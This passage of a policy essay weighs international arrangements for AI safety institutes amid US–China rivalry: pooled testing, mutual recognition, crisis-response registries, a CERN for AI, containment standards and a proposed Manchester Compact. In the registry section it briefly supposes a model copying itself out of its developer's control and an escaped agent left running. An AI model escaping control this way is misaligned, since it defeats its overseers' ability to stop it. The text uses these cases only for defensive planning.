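Restrictions and withdrawals in 2026 resembled the start of SSP3, a scenario that combines rivalry with falling investment in technology, but AI investment did not fit that scenario. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, private AI investment in the United States had reached a reported $110 billion, and China's AI investment was expected to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. Rivalry was one reason for this spending. Some countries are also offering more training. SSP3 therefore doesn't describe AI well so far. A scenario with intense rivalry and high investment would fit better, but it would be a new pathway because it contradicts one of SSP3's main assumptions.

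The distribution of access looked more like SSP4, with AISI well ahead of most other members of the Network. But a list of approved American organisations, such as the one the Commerce Department used in June, could fit either pathway. Which foreign testers gain access next will be more informative. Admitting wealthy partners but not poorer ones would suggest SSP4, while excluding all foreigners for long periods, however rich or friendly their countries are, would suggest SSP3.

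So far the signs have changed too quickly to show whether the world is moving towards SSP3. Access to models looked much better in mid-October than in mid-June, but a month later the chip rule pointed towards SSP3 again.

### Limits of the method

The SSPs cover most of a century, while the rules on access to AI models changed several times in five months. The SSPs are better suited to planning for resources, the part of an institute's capacity that changes most slowly, and are little help in predicting whether an institute will have access to a particular model next spring. An institute could use an SSP to plan staff and computers over the long term, and write separate scenarios for access and information that cover a year or two.

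The set also covers the wrong range of outcomes for AI. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that starting from sustainable development in general, instead of climate change, might have produced somewhat different pathways. A set designed for AI safety institutes could start from how hard it is to test dangerous models and how hard it is to get anyone to act on the results. In one of the four combinations, testing is easy but nobody acts, perhaps because every powerful model is open-weight and governments ignore the findings. None of the five SSPs clearly corresponds to that combination.

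Agreement between different sets of scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems. O'Neill and colleagues noticed that the same themes kept appearing in earlier environmental scenarios. They thought this might mean the themes matter, or that researchers had become used to one way of framing the problem. AI scenarios may have the same weakness if most of them start with a race between the United States and China.

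Readers can also mistake a vivid story for a forecast. Extra details make a story easier to imagine, but they can't make it more probable. If a story depends on five events, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Strategy games have an even stronger effect, because players take part in the story. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted players to realise that AI might advance faster than they expected, and saw large changes in what players believed. The facilitators also became much more worried about a military conflict over AI after running the game for years. Their worry may be justified, but they cannot learn how likely a war is from repeated sessions, because they wrote the rules and judged the results. Similarly, the Chinese side acted against Taiwan over chips in a third of recent games, but this does not mean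 there is a one-in-three chance that China will do so.

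## Proposals for institutions that survive division

Governments don't know how divided the world will be in five years, but they can choose arrangements that would keep working if relations got worse. The main proposals differ in how much cooperation they need from the United States and China. A few countries could pool their testing without either, while a worldwide agreement on safeguards would need both.

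### Small coalitions and pooled testing

In June 2026 an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

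A coalition of middle powers could go further and pool its testing. Members would agree which models to examine, divide the tasks by expertise, and run them on computers they jointly owned or rented. Each would receive all the results under common secrecy rules. The Network's nine members other than the United States could do this on their own. Pooling would protect their resources because they would share equipment. It would also protect their access to information because they would keep exchanging results if the United States stopped sharing its own.

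Ho and colleagues expect clubs of like-minded countries to reach decisions more easily than a global body, but warn that other countries may be harder to enlist later. As a reason for optimism, they note that many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards because they think it is in their own interest.

A coalition without the United States would have good testers but few frontier models of its own. It could download open-weight models without permission, but it would have to bargain for early access to closed ones, and its members would have more leverage if they acted together. Suppose early testing would cost a company £20 million in delays, and the company earns £5 million a year in each of the nine countries. If one country made testing a condition of sale, the company would probably leave, but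 if all nine did, leaving would cost it £45 million a year, and it would probably agree to the testing.

These figures are invented, and the tactic has limits. Countries that shut out a good model also deprive their own hospitals and security agencies of it, and no company can promise access that an American export order forbids.

### The case for several testers

A coalition could build one excellent laboratory or keep several. With several, one laboratory may find a fault that another misses. If two testers each find a given fault with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent, at least one finds it with probability 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. A third such tester would raise this to 0.973.

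In practice, testers tend to miss some of the same faults. Let q be the chance that one tester misses a fault, and ρ the correlation between the two testers' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults.

P(at least one finds it) = 1 − [q² + ρq(1 − q)]

With q at 0.3, the second tester adds 0.21 × (1 − ρ) to the first tester's 0.7.

| Testers | Chance that at least one finds the fault |
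|---|---|
| One, with access to the model | 70% |
| Two, with independent errors | 91% |
| Two, with partly shared methods (ρ = 0.5) | 80.5% |
| Two, with identical errors (ρ = 1) | 70% |
| Two, but only one has access | 70% |
| Two, and neither has access | 0% |

Testers raise ρ when they copy each other's methods, but their errors can be correlated even when their methods differ, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and two testers each find 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each tester finds 70% on average. Together they find nearly all the easy faults but only about 70% of the hard ones, or 85% overall, instead of the 91% they would find if their errors were independent. Testers with different specialities would do better, since a team in Nairobi may easily spot a fraud that a cybersecurity team in London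 overlooks.

When testers share tasks, prompts and judging models, one mistake can therefore mislead all of them. In the fraud strand of the Network's agent exercise, for example, all the scores went through the lead institutes' framework, so a flaw in it could have affected every result. Shared rules for reporting results are less risky, because they make results comparable without making the testers' errors more alike.

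More testers also raise more false alarms. If each tester wrongly reports a fault in 10% of sound models, and their errors are independent, two testers will together wrongly flag 19%. They can catch many of these mistakes by repeating each other's tests before telling the developer to delay a release.

Access matters more than the number of testers. If one foreign government decides whether both testers may see a model, and agrees with probability a, their chance of finding the fault is 0.91a. If a is below 0.77, a single tester with guaranteed access would do better. Adding a laboratory in another allied country wouldn't solve this, because the June order barred all foreigners at once. A ban on foreigners wouldn't affect an American tester, but the US government can keep that tester's findings from the public. One tester inside the United States and one outside would therefore be more robust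 than two inside or two outside.

### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's test result instead of repeating the test. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already do this for chemical safety tests that meet agreed standards. If ten AI safety institutes each tested the same 12 models a year, they would run 120 tests, but with full mutual recognition they would need only 12. Having two institutes test each model would take 24 tests and keep much of the benefit of a second opinion.

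Recognition protects resources, and it can also protect uptake if governments promise in advance to act on a partner's warning. Ho and colleagues outline a related but tougher system, in which an international organisation certifies countries whose oversight of AI meets its standards. Other states could refuse to import AI from uncertified countries.

A government may reasonably doubt a foreign institute's test results. The institute may have tested under political pressure, or the developer may have changed the model's filters since. Even honest testers can disagree. For example, CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of how far one model lagged behind its American competitors differed by about six months.

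Institutes could deal with part of this by regularly testing the same open-weight model without seeing each other's scores. Large differences would show where they should not yet rely on one another. Governments could also let recognition lapse whenever a developer changes the model substantially. Two countries that trust each other could begin on these terms without a treaty. Recognition between the United States and China would be much harder, because each would have to rely on the other's institute to report unfavourable results about its own country's companies.

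### Plans filed before a crisis

Even good testers will miss some dangers. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would coordinate their response if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority.

An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. One might describe a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the danger is. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file a plan. Each plan would state what would make the organization act, what it would do, and what money or staff it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.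 Exercises and real incidents would lead to better scenarios.

Suppose a cloud provider plans to disconnect an escaped agent as soon as the agent's developer confirms the escape. The developer plans to confirm it only after seeing the provider's logs, which the provider releases only after an investigation. Each plan looks sensible alone, but someone who read both in advance would notice that together they would leave the agent running.

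Filed plans could also make organisations more willing to act. Suppose acting costs a company 4 and saves it from a loss of 10, but only if a second company acts too. The first company should act only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the second will. A credible plan from the second company that raises the first company's estimate from 30% to 60% would therefore change its decision. Mengesha cites experiments with climate games in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred to cooperate.

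Mengesha considers a global scheme unrealistic as long as states distrust each other. Instead, one country, a pair such as the United States and Britain, or a group of companies could start a registry. They would aim for "interoperability over uniformity", with procedures that differ but are compatible enough to connect later. The first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

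Critics could object that a small registry is irrelevant without the other major players, and that nobody can enforce the plans. Mengesha replies that even a few members benefit from knowing what the others will do, and that lasting arrangements often grow out of overlapping small groups. Starting now with an imperfect registry would also give members practice they couldn't get by waiting for a perfect one.

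The reply is persuasive about starting small, but less so about enforcement. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and suggests that they could post a bond and lose it if they fail to act. That would require a contract or a law. Mengesha also suggests lighter regulation for organisations with good plans, but this could backfire if a company then took less care to avoid the emergency. Because the plans would be valuable to an attacker, Mengesha would let only the authority and relevant participants read the sensitive parts.

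### A CERN for AI

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share machines that few could build alone. Proposals for an AI equivalent vary so much that RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts them into five concepts. It recommends judging each by Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing an organisation's existing rivals, possible new ones, substitutes for what it offers, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers.

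Suppliers look like the greatest problem for a joint safety laboratory. It would need advanced chips, many of them designed in the United States, and access to closed models owned by a few companies. The alternatives to it would include those companies' own safety teams and national institutes such as AISI. A laboratory that duplicated their work with worse access would add little.

Ho and colleagues describe a project limited to safety research, which would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models. They doubt that it could get enough access to those models, and worry that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building them. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes merging the leading AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. This would solve the access problem, because the project would have its own models. But it would need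 agreement from the companies and at least the American government, and a mistake in its safety methods could affect every model it built.

A European version would need much less permission. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* presents it as a way to build trustworthy AI systems, and cites European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's call for such a centre. According to the same organisation's *CERN for AI*, no single European government or company can afford the investment needed to compete in large general-purpose models. This is a good argument for sharing costs, but it's mainly about competitiveness. A laboratory that has to catch up with American companies may be reluctant to delay its own models for safety reasons.

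In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, because unusual historical conditions made CERN possible and particle physics differs from AI research. Frazier finds a body like the UN's climate panel more feasible. It would depend less on secret models, but it could only assess what others had published.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a much cheaper alternative, a centre with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year. It would be modelled on RAND's early work on nuclear strategy, which over about 15 years helped to produce concepts such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). The institute argues that AI governance has no comparable vocabulary. Such a centre could survive a loss of access better than a laboratory, since its scholars would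 work mostly with ideas. It might help rivals understand each other, but AI models change every few months, so concepts that take 15 years to develop may come too late.

### Containment standards and an incident registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to deal with AI systems capable of serious hacking. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, says the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. They want the body to set industry-wide containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public. They also say developers should at first keep frontier models air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) and under independent oversight.

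The registry would mainly protect information. An incident channel between governments helps while an agent is still loose, whereas a registry lets other developers and testers learn from the case afterwards. Publication could wait until companies have fixed the flaws.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right, but containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures, so this is a weak argument against them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient for the risks from rogue systems. But European law may not apply to an American company's test of a model that it never offers in Europe.

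Air-gapping would prevent foreign institutes from testing closed models remotely, as they usually do. They would have to send staff to the developer's site or keep a copy of the model in their own secure laboratory. On-site visits might reassure American security officials, but officials could also block the visits by refusing visas.

The scientists want organisations that develop or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on formal oversight. Companies can adopt containment without an international agreement, but a body with authority over all the leading developers would need American and Chinese consent.

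### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham hopes for an agreement that includes both powers. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its year leading the G20 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles for each country to apply.

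The G20's membership is useful for this purpose because it includes eight of the Network's ten members and five states that signed WAICO's founding agreement (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa).

Burnham calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It has four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
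- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Manchester summit is scheduled for 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. For now the compact is only a British proposal (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

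President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the week of Burnham's UN speech, Business Standard reports. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* also quotes Trump as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the speech, a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could stop the compact there. That same month, Washington asked companies to withhold models from AISI, which weakened Britain's claim to be an honest broker by showing how much it depends on one of the parties.

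enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report from early December, says that some British officials imagine proceeding in two stages. The first would produce technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. The second, a formal global agreement, would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. One senior figure spoke of a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that some countries might go ahead first. If existing institutes applied the standards, there would also be no need for the new oversight body that Washington opposes.

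The danger is that everyone signs a compact that changes little. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House has its own voluntary accord with six technology companies, which have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and hold board reviews by the end of January. The United States could say that these auditors are the independent experts in Burnham's third guardrail, then sign the compact without giving AISI or any other foreign institute access to any model. To protect access, the compact would have to specify who may test a model, when, and with which safeguards switched off.

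Time is also short. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, yet the compact is due that month. Politico expected no separate AI session at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and a former British G20 negotiator expected detailed talks only in 2027. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, said that fully formed standards would take years. AISI was due to publish proposals before the summit, which would at least give other governments something specific to discuss.

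Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason to do so is that a British law could not govern what American companies do in the United States. But if the talks fail, Britain will have spent a year without giving AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain, which it could do without other countries' agreement.

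### Whose consent each design needs

A country can consent to an agreement by signing it or by not obstructing it. American companies could share models with a coalition of middle powers even if the United States did not join, as long as the US government did not forbid them to.

| Design | Part of capacity it mainly protects | American consent | Chinese consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled testing | Resources, information | Not for open-weight models; needed in practice for unreleased American models | Not for released open-weight models; probably needed for unreleased Chinese models |
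| Mutual recognition | Resources, uptake | Only if the United States takes part | Only if China takes part |
| Registry of response plans | Information, uptake | Not to begin elsewhere, but American companies must be free to file plans | Not to begin elsewhere |
| European research laboratory | Resources | Not to found it, but perhaps to buy its chips | No |
| Merger of leading AI projects | Access, resources | Yes | Yes, if it includes Chinese developers |
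| Containment and incident body | Mandate, information | Yes, to cover the leading American developers | Yes, to cover the leading Chinese developers |
| Manchester Compact | Mandate, access | Yes, as a G20 agreement | Yes, as a G20 agreement |

Either power could also agree and later withdraw. Members can prepare by keeping copies of shared test tools in several countries and collecting contributions a year or two ahead. They could also agree in advance which decisions the remaining members may take if one leaves.
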